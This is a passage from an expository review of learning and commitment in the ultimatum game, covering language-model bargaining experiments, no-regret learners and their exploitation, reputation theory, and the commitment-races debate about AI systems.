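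Repetition thus moved these agents towards the subgame-perfect outcome, although their average offer of 27 was still far from the minimum, and ten rounds are too few to show where offers would settle. Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners, who also had fixed partners, mostly moved to an equal split. But they played 100 million rounds with no known end, and their proposers could see the responder's last threshold.

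The late fall in refusals may mean that the responders learned to accept less, but it could also happen if their thresholds never moved. Suppose a responder always insists on 25. A proposer who starts at 40 and cuts the offer by 5 each round meets a refusal at 20, returns to 25 and stays there. If 300 proposers do this with partners whose thresholds differ, refusals first become more common and then nearly disappear, while the average offer falls and levels off. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether individual responders later accepted amounts they had refused before.

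A third possibility is that responders rejected offers in the middle rounds to get better ones, and stopped rejecting them when few rounds remained, much as the Jena students appear to have done.

The models' parameters do not change during such a game, so any adaptation must come from the record of earlier rounds. The models could be learning from payoffs, but the worked examples of Fan and colleagues show that a record can also change behaviour through simple copying. The agents also had personas and had learned from human text, so the experiment mixes all three sources of refusal. A more informative experiment would give the same model invented histories in which refusals were equally common but led to better offers in one version and had no effect on offers in the other.

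### Training one side to bargain

Reinforcement learning that changes a model's parameters is a clearer case of learning from payoffs. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B as a proposer against a fixed copy of the same model. The players could make counter-offers for four to eight rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The proposer trained in four batches of 400 conversations.

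The proposer's score was its share divided by half the pie, so an equal split was worth 1 and the whole pie was worth 2. Each turn after the first multiplied the score by 0.9. The average score in new games rose from 0.80 before training to 0.99 with the best method. If every game ended in a deal, a score of 0.99 would mean keeping 49.5% of the pie when the deal came on the first turn, 55% on the second or 61% on the third. Proposers learned to settle sooner and keep more, but they still ended up much closer to an equal split than to taking everything.

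The training was short, and the proposer opened every conversation with a scripted message asking what would be "a fair split". Both probably helped keep demands moderate. The responder could not learn, so the experiment cannot show whether it would still have been willing to refuse after training.

Results from price haggling suggest that training can make language models much harder bargainers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer against a fixed seller. On a standardized scale, the price it paid fell by about 0.45 under the conditions it had trained on, and its payoff rose by 0.34 or more. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice the share of the gains from trade that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort,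 so general reasoning ability evidently did not make up for a lack of practice at this task.

### Training both sides

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages about what the coins are worth to them, then claim coins simultaneously. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

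Over many rounds, both players do best if all the coins go to whoever values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. But within a round, claiming more always brings a player more coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Ordinary training led every model family to this greedy outcome, even though some of the models had been more cooperative earlier. The trained agents truthfully told each other how much they valued the coins, but still claimed all of them.

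This is the best evidence that cooperative habits learned from human text can disappear when payoffs work against them. It does not show that the same would happen in the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject a greedy offer and leave the proposer with nothing. Trust-and-Split has no veto, so a proposer who claims everything still gets at least half.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping like the methods in the previous section. It adds a term to the learning rule that encourages an agent to help its opponent when the agent has recently done well, and to harm the opponent when the agent has done badly. Agents trained this way earned 41.6 per round with each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and their opponents earned 30.0, whereas unconditional cooperators earned only 17.5 and their opponents earned 50.6. When a new model trained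 against one of these agents, it learned to cooperate because the agent retaliated against greed. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

Models can therefore learn from payoffs to punish greed. But an agent in Trust-and-Split retaliates by claiming more coins, which raises its own income in that round, whereas a responder who refuses an ultimatum gives up money. Whether training on payoffs would teach a language model to refuse, or to stop refusing, is an open question.

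### What training would do to a refusal

Many of these studies use GRPO, an algorithm that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. If all attempts earn the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found this in a simulated market. Late in training, small Qwen3 models traded so uniformly that every attempt in a group earned the same return, and the algorithm could no longer change their behavior, no matter how a rival behaved.

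The same thing could preserve refusals that a model learned from human text. If every proposer offers 20 out of 40 and the responder always accepts, the responder earns 20 every time and learns nothing from those games about how to answer an offer of 5. In practice, models may rarely test each other's thresholds. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Manning and colleagues (2025) compared 216 people with several leading models of the time. They found that the models made cautious, conciliatory proposals, which other models usually accepted, while people's proposals were refused more often.

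Low offers would have a stronger effect on a model trained with the original form of GRPO than on Roth and Erev's responders, who are slow to accept low offers because those offers pay so little. Suppose a model answers an offer of 1 eight times and accepts twice. The average payoff is 0.25, so an acceptance is 0.75 above average and a refusal 0.25 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's payoffs, which is 0.43, to give about 1.7 and −0.6. If the offer were 20 and the answers were the same, the payoffs and their standard deviation would both be twenty times larger, so the size of the offer would not change the result. Piche and colleagues leave out this division, so small payoffs still affect their agents less than large ones.

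A very firm habit of refusing low offers would be harder to remove. A model with a 99% chance of refusing an offer of 1 has only about an 8% chance of accepting it at least once in a group of eight attempts, and it learns nothing from a group with no acceptances. Meanwhile, a proposer that tries a range of offers soon learns that low ones earn nothing and higher ones are accepted. If it stops making low offers before the responder has accepted a few, the responder's habit of refusing them persists.

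## A learning agent facing an opponent that does not adapt

In most of the cases so far, both sides adapted to each other. If one side never changes its policy, the other learns whatever earns it the most against that policy. In the ultimatum game, this can give nearly the whole pie to the side that doesn't adapt, whether it proposes or responds.

### One fixed side and a pie of 40

Suppose a proposer offers 1 in every round, whatever the responder does. A responder with a threshold of 1 earns 1 unit per round, and a responder with any higher threshold earns nothing. When both sides learned, responders had little reason to start accepting low offers because proposers had mostly stopped making them. This proposer never stops, so the responder gives up 1 unit each time it refuses.

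Even a slow learner gives in fairly soon to a proposer that always offers 1. Suppose the responder follows Roth and Erev's basic rule, with forty thresholds that each start with a propensity of 1. Only the threshold of 1 earns anything, so only its propensity grows. On average, the responder needs about 200 rounds before it accepts half the time, and about 600 before it accepts 90% of the time. When both players learned by rules of this kind, most pairs had not reached the lowest offer after 100,000 rounds.

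The next offer here is 1 whether the responder accepts or refuses, so refusing is a loss at any discount factor, however patient the responder is. By contrast, the Q-learning responders of Zheng and colleagues gained by refusing because the proposer raised its next offer after a refusal.

Suppose that the responder never accepts less than 39. A learning proposer earns 1 unit from an offer of 39 and nothing from any other offer. It should settle on 39, but it has to try that offer first. A proposer that explores in one round out of 100, choosing among all forty offers, tries 39 about once in 4,000 rounds. A proposer that only tries offers next to its current one may never reach 39, because offers from 1 to 38 all earn zero and it can't learn from them that a higher offer would succeed. A responder who sees a fixed offer of 1 has an easier task, since it has only two answers to try.

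| Proposer | Responder | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers 1 | Learns | 39 | 1 |
| Learns, and tries every offer | Never accepts less than 39 | 1 | 39 |
| Always offers 1 | Never accepts less than 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns | Learns | 30 to 33 | 7 to 10 |

The last row shows the outcome of most runs in Gale and colleagues' model. The two committers in the third row never earn anything, because neither learns from the result.

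### What a no-regret learner concedes

These results hold for a broad class of algorithms. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever its opponent does.

If every offer is 1, the responder's best threshold earns 1 unit per round, so its total regret equals the number of offers it refuses. The share of offers that a no-regret responder refuses must therefore approach zero over time. If every offer is 9, a responder with a threshold of 9 has no regret even though it would refuse 8, so the no-regret guarantee does not require it to lower its threshold.

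The benchmark for a player that does not adapt is the Stackelberg payoff, the most it can earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, when the other player responds as well as possible. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. The player repeats the commitment strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then earns the learner less by at least some fixed amount, so a learner with little regret rarely chooses one.

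The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated actions. In the ultimatum game, every threshold above 1 is weakly dominated, but the conclusion still holds. Against an offer of 1, a threshold of 1 earns one unit more than any other threshold, and against a threshold of 39, an offer of 39 earns one unit more than any other offer. So either side can obtain close to 39 per round from a no-regret learner.

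The committed player doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that the Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as the player's payoff in any equilibrium, so a learner is at least as profitable an opponent as another player who also optimizes. With several learners, the optimizing player can earn less than the Stackelberg payoff, as in a game with two no-regret learners in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022).

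### Luring a learner further

In some games, an opponent that changes its behavior at the right time can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. Deng, Schneider and Sivan give an example in which one player, the optimizer, chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
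| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg payoff here is 0. It gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner first settles on Left. After the switch, Left loses 1 per round and its total soon becomes negative. Middle gains 1 per round, but it lost 1 per round in the first half, so its total only returns to 0 at the end. Right's total is 0 throughout, so the learner plays Right for most of the second half. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those rounds, an average of about 1 over the whole game. The learner earns about 0 per round, and no single column would have earned it appreciably more, so it has no regret.

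The trick works against "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based. The idea comes from Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017). *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* studies a seller who faces the same buyer many times, while the buyer's value for the item changes at random from round to round. A fixed price is an ultimatum from a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value.

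For example, suppose the item is worth $1 to the buyer a quarter of the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and 25 cents the other half of the time. Its average value is 50 cents, but no fixed price earns the seller more than 25 cents per round on average. Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can get almost the full 50 cents. It first gives the item away to high bidders, so that bidding high has been profitable, and then charges high prices while the buyer keeps bidding high. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, most of whom bid much as no-regret learners would, so the model is a plausible description of real bidders.

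In the ultimatum game, luring can add almost nothing to the Stackelberg payoff, which is already 39, because any accepted offer leaves the responder at least 1. Deng and colleagues also prove that luring can't work when the learner has only two actions, which rules it out in the minigame of Gale and colleagues. Luring is a greater danger in bargaining with private values or many possible terms.

### Algorithms that resist, and what they still accept

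A stricter standard, swap regret, closes this loophole. It measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing one action with another in just the rounds where it used the first. In the example above, the learner would have earned 1 more in each round where it played Right if it had played Middle instead, so its swap regret averages about half a unit per round even though its ordinary regret is zero.

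Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg payoff per round against a learner whose average swap regret vanishes. Whenever the learner chose a particular action, that action must have been close to the best response to the opponent's average behavior across those rounds. The opponent could therefore have earned about the same payoff by committing to that average behavior, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg payoff.

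Later work examines how far this protection goes. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) describes the converse: any no-regret algorithm that can't be manipulated must also have vanishing swap regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) finds that no meaningfully stronger regret guarantee exists for standard games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the opponent's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and that games played in several steps need stronger conditions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for learning rules that protect bidders, and *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) extends the question to games with several learners.

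These algorithms don't help a responder who faces a fixed offer of 1. They prevent the opponent from getting more than its Stackelberg payoff, but in the ultimatum game that payoff is 39 out of 40, so even a learner that is fully protected against manipulation ends up accepting 1.

A responder with a no-regret guarantee will eventually accept any positive amount that a proposer keeps offering, so to get more it has to give up the guarantee. A responder that always refuses less than 20 has a regret of 1 unit per round against a proposer that never offers more than 1, but it gets 20 from any proposer that studies its policy and adapts. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) treats the choice of a learning algorithm as this kind of commitment, made before the opponent decides how to play. It looks for the best algorithm to commit to when the opponent's payoffs are uncertain, and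 notes that in some games another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every opponent and better against some.

### Steering instead of standing still

Opponent shaping, which the COLA experiments applied to the ultimatum game, lies between learning and commitment. It can succeed where a fixed policy fails.

If the proposer that only tries offers next to its current one is offering 20, a responder that jumps straight to a threshold of 39 may never see an acceptable offer. A responder can instead lead the proposer up to 39 by raising its threshold to 21, waiting for the proposer to discover that 21 works, then moving to 22, and so on. If each of the 19 steps takes 100 rounds without a deal, the responder gives up 38,000 units that it would have earned at 20 per round. Earning 19 more units per round than before, it then recovers that loss in another 2,000 rounds.

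Unlike an agent that can commit, this responder has to know something about how the proposer learns. It also has to be the only agent trying to shape the other, whereas in the COLA experiments both agents did.

Computing the best way to steer a learner can be very hard, even for an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the exact learning rule. For this setting, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best plan. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the optimizer may randomize, but it concerns games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. It does not protect a learner in the 40-unit ultimatum game, where the optimizer can take 39 units just by repeating one offer.

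### Reputation among opponents who reason

A fixed policy can also work on opponents who reason about what they see instead of learning by trial and error. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who meets a new opponent in every round. Each opponent has seen all earlier play and thinks there is at least a small chance that the long-lived player is a committed type, who always plays the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to what it would get if it really were committed.

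In the proof, the long-lived player always acts like the committed type. Whenever an opponent thinks this action unlikely and then sees it, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the player is committed by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. After that, opponents expect the action and respond to it.

For example, suppose a responder chooses a threshold at the same time as each proposer makes an offer, and later proposers see both. Proposers at first think there is one chance in 1,000 that the responder always insists on 39, and that otherwise it may accept anything. A proposer who offers 39 keeps 1 unit, while one who offers 1 keeps 39 if the responder accepts. Offering 39 is better only if the proposer is more than 38/39 (about 97%) sure that the responder will insist on it. Each time a proposer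 offers less and the responder insists on 39, the probability that it always does so is multiplied by at least 39/38, so this can happen at most 265 times.

A responder who insists on 20 has much less convincing to do. Proposers will offer 20 once they believe the probability that the responder insists on it is above 19/39, or about 49%. If they again start at a probability of one in 1,000, they can be surprised at most 9 times. If both responders need the maximum number of rounds, the one who insists on 39 earns more in total only if the game lasts about 535 rounds or longer. A reputation for insisting on half takes far fewer rounds to build, which may be one reason that extreme demands are rare.

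The responder need not actually be committed. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) points out that proposers only have to expect the behavior, whatever they believe about its cause. But an imitator's reputation may not last. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains that if opponents see actions only through noisy signals, a player imitating commitment will sometimes deviate, because a single deviation is hard to detect. Over time these deviations reveal that the player isn't committed. A genuine committer never deviates, so it doesn't lose its reputation this way.

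The theorem also depends on the opponents being short-lived. Wolitzky suggests that if two equally patient players both want a reputation and their demands conflict, the natural outcome is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in. Even when both want the same outcome, they earn almost nothing in some equilibria. Two bargaining programs that meet thousands of times are closer to this case than to that of a responder who meets a series of strangers.

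### Threats that nobody tests

In an ordinary ultimatum game, proposers see only which offers the responder accepted or refused. When a responder accepts 20, they don't learn whether it would carry out its threat to refuse 5. Levine and Fudenberg note that their theorem needs modification when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a customer who decides whether to buy from a firm. If the customer buys and the firm makes an effort, both earn 1. If the firm makes no effort, it earns 2 and the customer loses 1. Customers who expect no effort don't buy, so the firm never gets a chance to prove them wrong. The firm can earn nothing forever, even if customers think it might be committed to making an effort.

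The ultimatum game helps a committed responder build a reputation, because a proposer who doubts its threat to refuse low offers has a reason to test it. A low offer lets the responder refuse publicly. Refusals disappear from the record only when proposers already expect them and stop making low offers. The record can then become outdated. For example, new proposers who see only recent games, in which the responder accepted 20, may offer 5 again, but the responder can restore its reputation by refusing.

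Refusals would still not correct a proposer that mistakenly concludes, as it might, that the responder refuses everything below 40. It then expects to earn nothing whatever it offers, so it may as well keep offering 1, and it never finds out that the responder would have accepted 39. The proposer must be completely certain of its belief, because even a tiny chance that the responder would accept 39 makes that offer worth trying.

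The problem is more serious if proposers can avoid a responder. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, study games in which short-lived players can decline to play, which hides what the long-lived player would have done. If proposers suspect a responder of demanding 39, they might make it no offers, and it would then have no way to show that it would settle for 20.

### Fixed agents in an adapting population

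A committed agent profits from agents that concede, so it earns less as they become rarer. Suppose agents recognize each other's type before bargaining over 40 units. Fixed agents always demand 39. Flexible agents accept the remaining 1 from a fixed agent and split equally with each other. If a share z of the population is fixed, a fixed agent earns 39(1 − z) on average and a flexible one earns z + 20(1 − z). Fixed agents earn more and spread until they make up 95% of the population. At that point, most encounters are between two fixed agents, who can't agree, and both types earn just under 2 units on average.

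A wider range of possible demands can make the result much less wasteful. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, models a population of "obstinate" agents, whose demands don't depend on whom they meet, and "sophisticated" agents, who adapt to what they expect the other agent to do. When everyone knows the size of the pie, evolution favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. Agents who demand exactly half can agree with each other, unlike those who demand more, who get nothing when they meet.

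Adaptable agents survive in Ellingsen's model if the environment is noisy enough. For instance, if the pie is sometimes 40 units and sometimes 20, two agents who always demand 20 will fail to agree whenever it is small, but an agent that adjusts can still make a deal. Fixed demands therefore do best when the stakes are predictable and agents can recognize each other's strategies.

In the two-offer game of Gale and colleagues, where agents can't recognize each other, fixed proposers have a large advantage over fixed responders. Low offers earn proposers less than fair ones only if more than a third of responders refuse them. A much smaller share of proposers who always offer low can undo a fair outcome, because they keep giving responders a reason to accept. If a share z of proposers is fixed, the share y of responders who accept low offers rises at a rate of at least y(1 − y)z, which never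 reaches zero. Without noise, any such minority eventually brings acceptance above two-thirds, and the other proposers then switch to low offers too. If responders have unbiased noise of 0.01, only about 0.75% of proposers need to be fixed for this to happen.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) considers the opposite intervention, in which fixed AI agents support fair splits. The model has 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human responders. Proposers offer either half the pie or a tenth, and responders either insist on half or accept a tenth. Humans tend to copy members of their own group who earn more, including AI agents, but the AI agents never copy anyone. Song and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends in each state over an unlimited period, with very rare mutations.

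| AI agents added | When payoffs hardly affect copying | When payoffs strongly affect copying |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who insist on half | 1 is enough for fair splits | About 58 |
| Proposers who always offer half | 1 makes human proposers fair, but responders only partly | No number tested works |
| Proposers who offer half only to those who insist on it | 1 makes fair splits more likely | About 8 |

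A single strict responder can be enough in the first column because copying is almost random there. Humans sometimes copy the AI agent, but it never copies them, so over a long time the population drifts towards its behavior.

When payoffs matter a great deal, the long-run tipping point of 58 strict AI agents, or about 37% of all responders, needs caution. With that many agents, if every human responder accepts a tenth, a proposer who makes the low offer still earns 0.57 on average, compared with 0.5 from offering half, so a population that has settled on low offers would tend to stay there. High offers earn more only with over 80 strict agents, or about 44% of responders. Applying the paper's formulas directly also puts the long-run tipping point at about 76 agents instead of 58. At this strength of selection, a move from one state to the other is so unlikely that no real population would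 last long enough for it to happen.

Proposers who always offer half give responders no reason to be strict, because they pay the same to responders who insist on half and those who accept anything. Proposers who offer half only to strict responders do give people a reason, as the informed proposers did in the model of Nowak and colleagues. If all human proposers are already fair, eight such agents are enough to give strict responders a higher income, 0.5 compared with 0.47. But if all human proposers make low offers, strict responders earn more only when there are more than 25 of these agents, a fifth of all proposers. A few agents can therefore help preserve fair splits but would have trouble establishing them. The model also assumes that these agents always know each responder's threshold.

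Song and colleagues set the number of AI agents in advance, regardless of what the agents earn. If the agents had to compete on income, a strict responder would die out in a population where low offers are common, because it rejects those offers and earns nothing from them. Someone else has to cover its losses until enough proposers change their offers.

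## The commitment-race argument and the kind of agent it assumes

A proposer that always offers 1 does very well against a learning responder, and a responder that never accepts less than 39 does equally well against a learning proposer. An agent that foresees this has a reason to fix its strategy before its opponent does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems might rush to commit for this reason, before thinking carefully about what to demand. The agents in this argument reason about each other and can bind themselves, while adaptive learners do neither, at least not deliberately.

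### Why agents would commit before thinking

Kokotajlo's argument concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If a responder has bound itself to refuse anything below 39, a consequentialist proposer offers 39, even if the responder did this only to extract the offer. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in to credible threats, and bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating.

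Reputation usually limits both tendencies. Even a consequentialist won't hand over lunch money if doing so will invite more bullying. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes of a single dispute are very high. The agent that commits first can then largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other with no better choice than swerving.

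"First" here refers to how much each agent knows about the other when it decides, not to clock time. An agent that works out its opponent's demand, perhaps by simulating the opponent, has a reason to give in to it, while an agent that commits without working it out may get the opponent to give in instead. Each therefore gains by committing early, although all would do better if everyone learned more before committing. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so consequentialists have a strong incentive to do this early too.

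Two agents that each commit without knowing the other's commitment may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose they divide 40 units, and agent A has no use for more than 20. The Nash solution gives each agent 20, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 13.3 and B 26.7. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each will regard the other as a bully and punish it.

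The argument works only if the other side notices a commitment before making its own, gives its best response however unfair the demand is, and faces a committer who is truly unable or unwilling to back down. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to bind themselves more easily than people do, because they can alter their own code. Kokotajlo does not predict disaster by default, and describes these claims as "weakly held".

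### Refusing with a probability

One remedy is to ignore threats. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom forces the other to work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person gains nothing. But in Parfit's story the bully forgets about the change and repeats the threat to get a coconut, and both die.

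Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has worked on decision theory for many years, proposed a milder rule in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. Suppose a responder demands 6 out of 10 dollars and will refuse anything less, while the proposer thinks 5 is fair. The proposer should offer 6 with a probability just under 5/6. The responder then averages slightly less than 5, so the demand earns no more than a fair one would have. In general, an agent that considers f a fair share for the other side should agree to a demand of d with probability

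p < f/d

The table gives the results when the pie is 10 and the fair share is 5. The actual probabilities, and the averages that depend on them, would be slightly lower.

| Demand | Chance of agreeing | Demander's average | Other side's average | Average lost to failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
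| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Relative to a fair split, the side that refuses bears nearly all of the loss. If the demander will ask for 6 whatever happens, the other side averages 3.33 by sometimes refusing, instead of the 4 it would get by always agreeing. It gives up this 0.67 for deterrence, much less than it would lose by refusing every time. The demander gets 1 unit less than it would from someone who always agreed.

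A responder can use the same rule for low offers. With a pie of 40 and a fair share of 20, it would accept an offer of 8 just under 63% of the time and an offer of 1 about 51% of the time. People already refuse low offers often enough that proposers do better by offering more, so human refusals have roughly the effect Yudkowsky wants, whatever causes them.

### If the other side does not adjust, or sees fairness differently

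Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Under the rule, committing earlier does not help a demander, because the chance of agreement depends only on the size of the demand.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that such a policy fully solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it or the other side chooses its demand in response, and neither is certain. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule refuses to let the other side's commitment determine the outcome, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. The other side may have committed to demanding 6 because it expected most agents to give in, making the commitment profitable on average. If it then meets an agent that does not give in, both lose.

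Disagreement about fairness causes losses even when neither agent is trying to exploit the other. In the example with 40 units, B asks for 26.7 and A considers 20 fair, and each amount is what some standard theory of fair bargaining recommends. Under Yudkowsky's rule, A agrees just under 75% of the time, so about a quarter of the deals fail, and B averages about 20 units and A about 10.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent could punish others for having the wrong standard of fairness. The best response would then be to adopt that agent's standard, just as the best response to Yudkowsky's rule is to make a fair demand. Yudkowsky answered that a sensible agent would refuse to adopt it, and that the punisher would gain nothing. The commenter replied that the agent that refuses loses money too.

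An earlier proposal by Yudkowsky lets agents with different standards of fairness compromise. After a rejection, an agent offers outcomes that are worse for both sides, especially itself. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, it might next offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Rejecting the fair outcome therefore never helps the other side. DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part, because an opponent who no longer fears conflict might start with a higher demand.

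Updateless agents also face this difficulty. An updateless agent does not need to rush to commit before it understands bargaining, but if two such agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's choices.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that an unfair demand need not be profitable, which refutes the simple claim that the first to commit must win, but it doesn't show that demanders will know this in time. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, commented that nobody had managed to build Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that a structural problem remained. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, though for a different reason than Yudkowsky's.

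### Defences that agents already have

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reply. An agent that refuses unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, so the two disagree mainly about whether the AI systems people build will behave this way.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo was more optimistic. He argued that real agents, whether biological or artificial, do not start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. They have usually learned or evolved some defences against exploitation, such as anger and the desire for revenge in people. Agents that make exploitative commitments in a population with such defences waste resources on fights and may unite everyone else against them.

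Dai doubted that these defences are strong, because people often give in to threats and AI systems that learn from people might do the same. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. This is a fair point about societies with governments, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that no authority can police. It also suggests that institutions protect people more than their willingness to refuse does.

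### Commitments that nobody sees

An early commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If both drivers in a game of Chicken wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment. The blindfolded driver will act on prior beliefs alone, hoping that the other driver sees the blindfold and swerves.

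Making agents more transparent could therefore help or harm. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that countries that monitor each other closely may catch a dangerous commitment while it is still in preparation. But transparency can also encourage commitment, since a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if he knows nobody is watching. Even access to an opponent's source code may not show what the opponent will do because, as DiGiovanni points out, someone still has to verify that the code governs its behavior.

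### Could superintelligence solve the problem?

In April 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that a superintelligent AI could easily avoid commitment races. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it does not look at the other side's commitment before making its own. It should then choose a commitment under which slightly incompatible demands do only slight damage. In the post's example, both sides claim 51% of a pie and each destroys part of the other's share, with a larger penalty the further it falls short of its own demand. Each ends up with 47%. If both demand d per cent, the same rule leaves each with

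200 − 3d

per cent, so demands of 60% leave each side with only 20%. That is still better than the nothing that two committed players get in the ultimatum game, but it depends on being able to destroy part of a share.

Four days later, the post's writer identified a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by making an exception for opponents that had bound themselves without anticipating it. The agent would then get something from these opponents instead of fighting them, and because they hadn't anticipated the exception, it could not have encouraged their demands. But if many agents reason this way, binding oneself in ignorance becomes profitable again.

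Greater intelligence may not help agents converge on one solution. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can become trapped by their starting beliefs and fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni adds that the best way to bargain depends on the opponents an agent faces, so two highly capable agents that have faced different opponents could settle on different methods.

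Another approach is to limit the damage when demands clash. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, set out a programme of work on safe Pareto improvements, building on a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose one AI system demands 50% of a disputed resource and another demands 80%, and the second would trigger a doomsday device if they failed to agree. They could keep the same demands but agree in advance to fight without the device. They do not have to agree on what is fair, which is an advantage over Yudkowsky's rule. But if a fight will do less damage, either side may demand more, so each will want assurance that the other's demands won't rise. Researchers also haven't fully settled the conditions under which both would choose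 the same improvement.

### Putting a learner in the consequentialist's place

An agent that payoffs have shaped meets each of the argument's three conditions differently.

| What the argument needs | Kokotajlo's consequentialist | An agent shaped by payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The other side notices the commitment | By reasoning, simulation or an announcement | Through the results of its own actions |
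| It gives its best response | As soon as it knows | Gradually, over many encounters |
| The committer cannot back down | It can bind itself deliberately | It changes when another action pays better, unless its learning stops |

If a responder announces a threshold of 39, the announcement alone does not affect a proposer that follows Roth and Erev's rule, because the proposer learns only from the payoffs of its accepted and rejected offers. Committing before such a proposer has thought about the game brings no special advantage, since the proposer never thinks ahead.

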